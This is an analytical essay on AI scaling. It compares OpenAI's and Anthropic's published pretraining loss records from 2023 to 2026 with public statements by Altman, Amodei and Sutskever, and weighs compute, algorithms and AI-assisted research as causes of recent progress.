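Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and extended it to 100,000, and the run stayed close to the forecast. This tested the curve over only a doubling of compute, while Marin's pretraining forecast covered a 300-fold increase. The ceiling also depended on the recipe. Storing the output of the network's last layer more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. If the fit was right, no amount of compute would have produced that gain under the old recipe.

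In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* reported another straight-line trend. Its model's scores in mathematics and coding rose log-linearly over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, meaning that each multiplication of the training by the same factor added the same number of points. This is consistent with the S-shaped curve, because the middle of an S looks straight when training is plotted on a logarithmic scale. By the end, the model scored 97 percent on the 2025 AIME, so it could gain at most three more points. Microsoft can sensibly switch to a harder exam, on which scores will start lower, but if researchers replace each exam as scores approach 100 percent, they will never see the curve flatten.

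### GPT-4o and o3

Two OpenAI models show how much ability can rise while pretraining barely changes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to OpenAI's publication of its loss record, Jared Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The figures below come from a Chinese account of his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss is measured on OpenAI's own code. The score is on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests into one number, created by the research group Epoch AI.

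| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by 0.2 percent and the score rose by 22 points. For comparison, Epoch's own index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. GPT-4.5 involved more pretraining and had a clearly lower loss, but it scored 12 points less than o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

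*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but o3 also reasons for much longer than GPT-4o when it answers, so these figures can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of inference compute. Separating them would require testing one base model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same limit on answer length. The scores also aren't a controlled comparison between companies. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the two companies measure loss on different data, and the AECI tests used different settings.

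The causes of the wider trend are also hard to separate, because, as Epoch AI notes, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and higher inference compute all arrived within a few months of one another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that, on three of four measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

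In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help its researchers write code. The two explanations have different implications for scale, because under the first the speedup comes from a new use of compute, and under the second it comes from faster research.

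In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that methods other than pretraining mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, reinforcement learning brought out abilities that GPT-4o had already gained in pretraining. Researchers disagree about how often this is true. Training that raises a model's success on a problem from one try in a hundred to ninety makes an existing ability reliable, while training that lets it solve a problem it had never solved in any number of tries adds a new ability. Some experiments have found mainly the first effect, but others found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model raised its success both on a single try and over many tries.

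Whether o3 is a success for scale depends on whether scale means larger pretraining runs or more compute of any kind. o3 is evidence against a prediction made in early 2024 that larger pretraining runs would bring the next large gain, and GPT-4.5's lower score is further evidence against it. But o3 can count as a success for the broader prediction that more compute of some kind would bring that gain. It partly fits *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which predicted that ability would come from enlarging one simple method. OpenAI got this gain by adding a second method and then enlarging that.

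### Amodei's seven factors

Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that reinforcement learning is "just the same" as pretraining, and that Anthropic sees the same log-linear gains across a wide variety of tasks, well beyond mathematics contests. By his account, the "Big Blob of Compute" document already covered reinforcement learning, because its fifth factor, a scalable objective, includes reaching a goal.

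This is more than hindsight, since OpenAI was already scaling reinforcement learning in Dota at around the time he wrote the document. But he has also described the hypothesis loosely. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes him as saying that every once in a while the thing being scaled changes a bit. The essay criticizes AI companies for promoting reinforcement learning while playing down how little progress they had made in scaling pretraining after GPT-4. Pretraining has since recovered. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. The objection to the wording still holds, however, because if the thing being scaled can change whenever the old one slows down, no slowdown counts as evidence against scaling.

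The seven factors have the same weakness. If a model improves because its makers cleaned the training text, that supports the third factor, data quality, and if it improves because they rewarded correct answers, that supports the fifth. ScaleRL's more precise last layer fits the sixth and seventh factors, which cover numerical stability, though it also looks like a case of a clever technique mattering more than compute. If a very large run disappoints, its makers can say that the data was too narrow or the objective was wrong. It is hard to think of an improvement that fits none of the seven. Perhaps a network design that learns from far fewer examples would, although a defender of the factors could say that it helps the compute to flow.

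The hypothesis could still have been wrong, because its list leaves out rules of grammar, a separate module for logic and a copy of the brain's layout. It would have been in serious doubt if the researchers who treated reasoning as a separate problem had succeeded and language models had stayed poor at reasoning however much anyone trained them. Instead, training language models with general methods produced models that reason well. This supports Amodei's prediction about which kind of method would succeed, but it is much weaker evidence about how large a machine anyone should buy.

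Patel paraphrased for Amodei Sutton's objection to the methods themselves. The argument was that if companies have to build special training environments to teach a model to use PowerPoint or a web browser, the model probably lacks the core of human learning, and the companies are "scaling the wrong thing". Patel wasn't sure that Sutton would put it this way.

Amodei replied that reinforcement learning is a distraction here, because pretraining raises the same puzzle of why models need trillions of tokens when people don't. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over seventy years would cover about 3 billion words, while Microsoft pretrained its model on 30 trillion tokens, several thousand times as much. Amodei said the gap exists because a model starts from random numbers, whereas evolution has already shaped a child's brain. He placed pretraining somewhere between evolution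 and a person's own learning, and said that a trained model can learn quickly from what it reads in a single long session.

Patel then asked why companies still build so many training environments if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that Anthropic's aim is to make skills generalise, not to teach each one separately. As reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics to code and then to many other tasks, he expects models to generalise from it, as GPT-2 did from broader text.

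He admits that the puzzle is real but guesses that it doesn't matter. He may be right for customers, since a model that does the accounts well is useful however it learned. But Sutton's objection is about whether a better way of learning exists, and good results from the current one can't rule that out. If someone found a method that needed a thousandth of the data, today's models would still work, but a company that had spent its money on scaling the old method would be in a much weaker position.

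### Algorithms and the 10²⁶ figure

Amodei told Patel that all the cleverness, including new methods, "doesn't matter very much". Ten months later, his co-founder Kaplan gave an account that seems to conflict with this. According to 机器之心, he said that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan also thinks a developer with no limits on its pace of research could stay at the frontier without any single run above that figure.

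Training the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so 10²⁶ is only 2.6 times as much. Some of the Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations advanced the frontier. Microsoft's model uses about 35 billion parameters for each token, and by the usual estimate its training before reinforcement learning took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of Llama's. Microsoft AI still describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests.

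Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point about compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that much of the recent gain had come from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up even if training runs did not grow much. Both men worked on the 2020 scaling laws paper, so they are unlikely to be neglecting compute. They are also arguing for a policy, since Anthropic wants regulators to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that many capable models would not reach. The lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, which makes the disclosure more credible. But the company hasn't published figures for individual models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from algorithms and how much from compute.

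"Most" also allows for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and in the discussion under it, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶. If the very best ones did, compute still mattered most for the top models. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore bet heavily on compute even if no single training run is enormous.

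Amodei and Kaplan may also be using different categories. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 could count as scaling, because OpenAI used more compute after pretraining, or as algorithmic progress, because it changed the training method. An improvement counted as both can support the claim that scale drives progress and the claim that algorithms do. Amodei may have meant only that no special trick is needed for each new ability, in which case methods that save compute don't contradict him. But then his hypothesis gives no reason to prefer a machine ten times larger over an equivalent gain in efficiency.

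### Methods that pay off only at scale

A better defence of scale is that it is hard to separate from better algorithms, because some methods save little compute in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example based on mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In the example, this design matches an ordinary network with 1.1 times less compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times less in a run of 10²⁵. If the saving grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in operations, it is about 1.8 times at 10²².

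Suppose a company discovers the design when its runs use 10²² operations and later scales them up to 10²⁵. The final model is as good as one that used 4,000 times the original compute with the old design. Dividing up the credit depends on the order in which one counts:

compute first: 1,000 from compute × 4 from the design = 4,000

design first: 1.84 from the design × about 2,170 from compute = 4,000

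Both lines are correct, so the design's contribution has no single measure. Someone who favours scale can say that over half of the design's apparent fourfold saving came from the larger machine, while someone who favours algorithms can say that the company would have needed a machine four times as large without the design.

Measurements suggest that this effect is large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. They could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold only when they measured how the gains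 grew with compute. The largest share came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, because a transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. At least when loss is plotted against compute, the transformer is therefore an important exception to Baidu's 2017 finding that better designs left the slope unchanged.

Microsoft AI, by contrast, warns that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute grows, so it tests each change on a series of increasingly large models before adopting it. These findings are compatible because a company tries many ideas, most of the gains fade, and the ideas that survive in its largest models are the ones whose gains held up or grew. The size of a gain also depends on how efficiency is measured. One alternative arrangement of experts in Microsoft's network was 1.03 times as efficient as the chosen one when measured in operations,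 but only 0.82 times as efficient when measured in training time.

Davidson asks whether AI systems that improve their algorithms could speed up progress without more chips. This is less likely if many improvements need growing compute, but he thinks the correction is small. In his example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 level of compute, however, the new methods match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. The increase in compute therefore inflates the gain only modestly over a single year. His numbers are invented, and he asks companies to publish real ones. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he still considers it possible that algorithmic progress would slow greatly if training compute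 stopped growing.

Scale dependence therefore supports only part of the claim that compute matters more than cleverness. It explains why a clever method may need a lot of compute, but doesn't show that the amount must keep growing. If Kaplan is right that most of the year's Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, much of the recent progress happened on runs not much larger than the biggest of 2024.

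### Versions that could fail

The hypothesis becomes testable again once its supporters say what they are holding fixed. For instance, they could claim that if the training method and the mix of text stay the same, pretraining loss will keep following a curve fitted to smaller runs. That claim would be wrong if a well-tuned large run finished with a loss far above a forecast registered in advance. Marin's forecast passed this test, though for a run well below today's frontier. Supporters could not excuse a failure by pointing to gains from reinforcement learning, because those gains don't affect pretraining loss.

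For reinforcement learning, the claim has to specify the test as well as the training recipe. A founder who believes in log-linear gains could publish a forecast for ten times the compute used so far, on a test where scores are still around 50 percent. In the invented case above, a result of 60 percent would refute the straight line because scores would have levelled off early, while 73 percent would refute the S-shaped curve because it is above the curve's ceiling. Switching to a new test afterwards would not undo either refutation.

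Amodei's prediction about generalisation could also prove wrong. He told Patel that models already carry skills over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he had some doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. A strict version of the prediction would be that more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code also improves work that nobody trained the model to do. That version would be wrong if the trained subjects improved rapidly for a long period while the others hardly improved. The measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration is a slight reason to doubt the prediction, but it is a programming test with unusual restrictions, so the result isn't conclusive.

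The claim most in doubt is that growth in training compute contributes more than better methods. It conflicts with Kaplan's report of a period of several years in which algorithms supplied most of the gain. His evidence comes from one company and he hasn't published the calculation, but nobody is better placed to make it. A supporter could fall back on the narrower claim that new methods help mainly because runs have grown. If so, the methods of 2026, used with the training compute of 2023, would do little better than the methods of 2023. Any large AI company could test this for a small fraction of the cost of a new frontier model.

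Sutton and Amodei really disagree about the last claim, that no new principle of learning is needed. A system that learned in a different way and matched the best language models with a tiny fraction of their data and compute would refute it. Such a system might never appear, so the claim also needs a deadline. Amodei gave one when he estimated a 90 percent chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. If that hasn't happened by 2036, either his estimate was wrong or the outcome he gave a 10 percent chance occurred.

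## Leaders' statements compared with the training record, 2023 to 2026

Altman, Amodei and Sutskever argued about scale in public for years before outsiders could check their claims about pretraining. Anyone could test a released model, but its scores also reflected reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and companies kept their pretraining losses secret. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses. Readers can now compare these leaders' claims with their companies' measurements.

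### Two loss records

OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same set of its own code, kept out of the training data. 虎嗅网's news article *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) gives approximate losses for the first two models. 机器之心 gives several of the later losses, along with Anthropic's. 机器之心 dates Claude Fable 5.2 to September 2026, but Anthropic introduced that model in November.

| Date | OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
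|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| May–June 2024 | GPT-4o | 0.904 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| November 2026 | unreleased model | 0.732 | unreleased model | 0.225 |

The companies measured loss on different text, so Anthropic's lower losses don't mean its models predict better. On OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 percent, compared with about 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

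The loss of OpenAI's models fell quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss began to fall steeply again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 only reached about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in early 2025.

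Cotra and Denain, writing for the nonprofit evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, so OpenAI's later rate of progress is about seven times its earlier one. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

The first of those lines averages the quick improvement up to GPT-4 with the long flat stretch after it. Starting the comparison at GPT-4 would make the change in 2026 look even more abrupt. Over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about a third of the recent rate.

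机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as clearly steeper in 2026, but that depends on which models are included. Among the released models it lists, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fell by 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, and by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. So the rate rose somewhat after early 2025 but not again in 2026. A clear acceleration appears only among Anthropic's unreleased models, whose loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year, but three models over three months are weak evidence.

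Anthropic's released models show no break like OpenAI's. Between March 2023 and February 2025, Anthropic's loss fell by 11 percent, while OpenAI's barely moved except in GPT-4.5. Anthropic may have been catching up from a weaker start, but its progress makes it unlikely that OpenAI had reached a general limit on pretraining.

### Seven statements

In the table below, a statement "followed" the evidence if measurements already supported it, "ran ahead" if it claimed more than anyone had measured, and "lagged" if newer measurements had already superseded it. For leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, the measurements include model losses that their companies kept private.

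| Date | Speaker and claim | Public evidence at the time | Company record, now public | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Altman: the era of giant models is ending | Chinchilla | GPT-4 had just lowered the loss by 0.08 | Followed, on parameter count |
| Nov. 2024 | Altman: "there is no wall" | o1's graphs; press reports of a slowdown | OpenAI's loss nearly flat since GPT-4 | Followed for reasoning models, ran ahead for pretraining |
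| Nov.–Dec. 2024 | Sutskever: pretraining gains have plateaued | The same reports | Flat at OpenAI, and at Anthropic since June | Followed as a description, ran ahead as a forecast |
| Feb. 2025 | Altman: arbitrary spending buys predictable gains | Published scaling laws; o1 and o3 | GPT-4.5 at 0.876 | Ran ahead |
| Nov. 2025 | Sutskever: the age of scaling is over | Google's report of a large pretraining gain | OpenAI flat; Anthropic falling | Followed OpenAI's record, lagged Google's and Anthropic's |
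| Feb. 2026 | Amodei: pretraining and reinforcement learning both still bring gains | Released models, no losses | Anthropic's loss falling steadily | Followed |
| 2026 | Altman: researchers underestimated scaling | GPT-3 and later models | Steep fall after February | Followed on the past, ran ahead on the cause |

At MIT in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, Altman said he thought the industry was at "the end of the era" of "giant, giant models" and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. He compared the interest in parameter counts to the race for clock speed among chip makers in the 1990s and 2000s. He had good evidence, because Hoffmann and colleagues had shown a year earlier that the largest models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. His remark was about model size and gave no reason to expect OpenAI to want less compute.

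It was also a fairly good forecast of what OpenAI would sell. For almost three years its main products had about the same loss as GPT-4 and improved mainly through reinforcement learning and long reasoning. But OpenAI was still preparing a giant model, code-named Orion, which it later released as GPT-4.5.

### Orion and the reported slowdown

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's Orion model improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and that it might not be reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He called the 2010s the age of scaling and said the field had returned to an age of "wonder and discovery".

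The records support much of this reporting. GPT-4.5 lowered OpenAI's loss by about 0.034 compared with GPT-4, less than half the previous improvement of 0.08. At Anthropic, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279. The flat period Sutskever described was therefore real, but the three Sonnets may have had similar base models, in which case their equal losses don't show what a larger model would do.

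A rough calculation shows why an informed person could have expected gains to keep shrinking. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company in 2024, estimated that each step of 0.5 in the version number meant about ten times the pretraining compute. By that estimate, the first tenfold increase would have lowered the loss by 0.08 and the second by 0.034, about 43 percent as much. If later gains had kept shrinking in the same proportion, the third tenfold increase would have lowered the loss by 0.014, and all increases from the third onward by only 0.025 in total, so the loss would never have fallen below about 0.85.

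GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 0.761. The calculation used only three models and a rough estimate of their compute, so its failure isn't surprising. It also assumed that OpenAI would keep using similar methods and data. A curve fitted to one set of methods and data doesn't limit what better ones can achieve, but much of the argument about whether pretraining had "hit a wall" treated such curves as limits on pretraining in general.

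Altman answered the reports on 13 November 2024 by posting "there is no wall" on X. He had good evidence from outside pretraining at the time. OpenAI had published graphs of o1's accuracy two months earlier, and in December it announced o3, which improved greatly on GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. His statement was right as a defence of progress in general, but it misled anyone who took it to mean that larger pretraining runs were still improving models as much as before, because OpenAI's own figures showed a smaller gain from Orion.

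In December 2024, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining "as we know it" would end because compute was still growing but data was not. "We have but one internet," he said. His claim is hard to test because he gave no date. Within two years, OpenAI's loss was no longer near its 2024 level. But if companies now rely heavily on text that models have written or improved, pretraining in 2026 may already differ from the kind he said would end.

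### February 2025 to November 2025

Altman published *Three Observations* on 9 February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February. The essay suggested that any amount of spending would bring predictable gains, and GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's main chance to show this for pretraining.

GPT-4.5's loss was 3 percent lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. But OpenAI published no loss forecast made before training, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain was predictable. Developers paid $75 for each million tokens that GPT-4.5 read, compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July because the newer GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many tasks at a much lower price.

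The first large pretrained model OpenAI released after Altman's essay achieved a lower loss, but within two months OpenAI judged that it wasn't worth selling to developers given its cost. This is direct evidence against the economic part of Altman's argument, at least for that model at that time, though it doesn't refute a scaling law.

Altman's statements also moved in the opposite direction from his company's results. He announced the end of giant models just after the loss had fallen by 0.08. He was most confident about unlimited spending near the middle of the flat stretch, when nearly two years of work had lowered the loss by at most 0.034. His confidence in 2025 probably came from the better results of reasoning models, since OpenAI had no recent run of falling pretraining losses.

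In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Some public evidence against this view had appeared a week earlier, when Google released Gemini 3 and its researcher Oriol Vinyals wrote that pretraining had contributed a jump as big as any the team had seen. Google gave no loss figures, but Vinyals had seen the results and was contradicting the popular belief that scaling was over.

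Within three months, OpenAI's loss was falling faster than ever. This counts less against Sutskever than it seems to, because a few days after the interview he clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing. He therefore expected the loss to keep falling. If research contributed more than larger runs to the fall in 2026, he was right about what the field needed, and wrong only if he expected that research to require a break with pretraining.

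### Amodei and Altman in 2026

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining was still bringing Anthropic gains and that reinforcement learning was now doing the same. Outsiders could not check the pretraining claim at the time. Anthropic later disclosed that its models' loss fell by about 10 percent between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, which supports him. It released Mythos Preview two months after the interview, so it had probably finished pretraining the model by the time he spoke. Amodei also made the more ambitious claim that cleverness matters little compared with compute and the other factors on his list. Kaplan's later view was that algorithms contributed most, and a curve of loss against date can't show which view is right.

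At Stanford in 2026, Altman said that a generation of researchers had underestimated scaling and that the data clearly supported more of it. He had a strong case on the history. Few researchers expected a larger version of GPT-2 to do what GPT-3 did, and after Gopher, Chinchilla and GPT-4 there was overwhelming evidence that more training compute lowers the loss. But OpenAI had gone almost three years without much progress in pretraining for its main products, so it, like the researchers he criticised, had missed gains available from pretraining.

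If he meant the recent results too, he was claiming to know their cause. OpenAI may have private evidence, such as the compute used for each model, that larger runs produced most of the fall, but it hasn't published any.

### What a curve against time leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic plotted loss against dates rather than against compute, which is what scaling laws relate to loss. Raschka took OpenAI's record as proof that pretraining hasn't plateaued, but asked to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

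Suppose a company trains a model every year with the same compute and methods, and gets a loss of 0.90 three years running. In the fourth year it uses 30 times as much compute. Under the 2020 law, the new loss is 0.90 × 30^−0.05, or about 0.76. A plot of loss against time would be flat for three years and then drop sharply, even though all four models lie on one smooth curve of loss against compute.

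Those numbers are close to OpenAI's own, which fall from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Ordinary scaling could have produced the break if OpenAI increased its compute by around 30 times and if the 2020 exponent applies to its code. GPT-4.5 is a reason to doubt the second condition. It used about ten times GPT-4's compute, by Karpathy's estimate, but its loss was only about 4 percent lower, while the 2020 law predicts 11 percent. At that rate of improvement, going from 0.904 to 0.761 would have taken more than ten thousand times the compute, which nobody could have bought. So either OpenAI had much better methods or data by 2026, or GPT-4.5 is a poor guide to what larger runs could achieve.

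A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also weakens the comparison between GPT-4 and later models. OpenAI made the change with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. For example, a model with an average loss of 0.90 on a file of 1,000 old tokens has a total loss of 900. If the new tokenizer cuts the file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has the same total, but its average is about 0.95, which makes it look worse.

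If OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by more than the published figures show, and the flat stretch is less flat than it appears. The steep fall in 2026 would need a different explanation, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about the limits of scaling, suspects that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes OpenAI's admission that the test set is small. The small size is less of a problem for ranking the models, which are all tested on the same easy and hard passages, than for drawing conclusions about other text. A change in the training data could affect results on a few thousand lines of unusual code but have little effect on English prose.

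In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested a criticism that the post attributes to Ord, that a test on code may exaggerate recent models' progress because they train on more code. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The three sets of losses agreed closely, and the main result hardly changed with the choice of text. This suggests that code is a reasonable test for those models. However, OpenAI may have shifted its training text towards code more than the developers of those models did, and its own codebase is narrower than Ivanov's collections.

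Training decisions can also change the loss without changing the product. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several, including how the learning rate falls at the end of training, additional training objectives, and test data in an unfamiliar format. He was explaining how a company could raise its measured loss to stay within an agreed limit, but companies also make such choices for ordinary reasons. The differences in loss between GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 are all below 0.01, so it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from them.

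Even a perfect record of loss would not settle claims about ability. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.002 and its capability score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the score rose by 4.8 points. METR likewise found that gains in OpenAI's capability scores hadn't sped up nearly as much as the fall in its loss. After OpenAI published, Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

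### Three explanations of the 2026 break

For most of 2024 and 2025, reinforcement learning gave OpenAI larger gains than GPT-4.5 had, so the company had reason to prioritize it over pretraining. The fall in 2026 may have resulted from OpenAI training larger models again. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026) combines this explanation with another, that OpenAI's researchers had kept finding better methods in the meantime and applied them all at once.

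gw relies mainly on public information. It is widely accepted, in gw's view, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, Brockman described a model with the code name Spud as two years of research coming to fruition. That is close to the break METR found. Outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, and gw puts five to six months between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. This would have allowed OpenAI to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and then use its spare compute for a few larger runs that may have overlapped. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and faults METR for leaving it out.

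The explanation fits the comparison with Anthropic well. A company that had neglected pretraining would have a flat curve followed by a steep one. Anthropic's released models have a steadier curve, as expected from a company that kept working on pretraining. If something had suddenly made pretraining easier for everyone in early 2026, their curve should have steepened then too.

But whether the fall in loss came from larger runs or better methods matters for Altman's and Amodei's statements. If OpenAI used 30 times more compute for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-4o, the 2020 law can account for the entire fall, and Altman's case for scale is strong. If it used only three times as much, the law accounts for about a third, and the rest must have come from methods or data. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the training compute next to each loss. That would give its competitors useful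 information, though it has already given them some by publishing the losses.

A third explanation is that AI systems have started to speed up the research. 虎嗅网 reports that one OpenAI researcher credited a key insight in the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra to discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Another researcher's idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. OpenAI also found that in October 2026 its agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

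AI assistance is unlikely to have caused the initial break, because the models that came out around February and March 2026 were based on research from the previous year or two, and even in March the agents failed at more than three quarters of those tasks. It better explains why the loss kept falling so quickly through the autumn.

The strongest evidence for AI-assisted progress comes from Anthropic. METR staff with access to the company's internal data concluded that capabilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The unreleased models don't fit the view that there was a single jump with Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise, although the released models alone could support it. METR's researchers thought that progress may have first sped up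 for a mixture of reasons, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still faster.

Outsiders can't check that last step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

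In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to multiply research labour to double the pace of progress in capabilities. That progress comes from training compute and better methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so doubling their working speed doesn't double their output. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, output grows only with the square root of labour, and the faster improvement in methods would take four to nine times the labour at the start. Cotra puts the figure at perhaps ten times by now because good ideas get harder to find.

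Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close. But people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra hadn't seen the unredacted report either. The model also illustrates that AI-assisted research depends on scale, because it needs compute for the experiments and for running the AI researchers, even if the final training runs stay the same size.

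These explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If OpenAI has been catching up, the curve should flatten once it has used its backlog of ideas and spare compute. If AI is now driving the research, the steep fall should continue or steepen. At METR's recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's released models would go from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months. At the earlier rate of 0.022, the same drop would take nearly three years. The unreleased model, at 0.732, would fit the faster rate if OpenAI releases it by early 2027.

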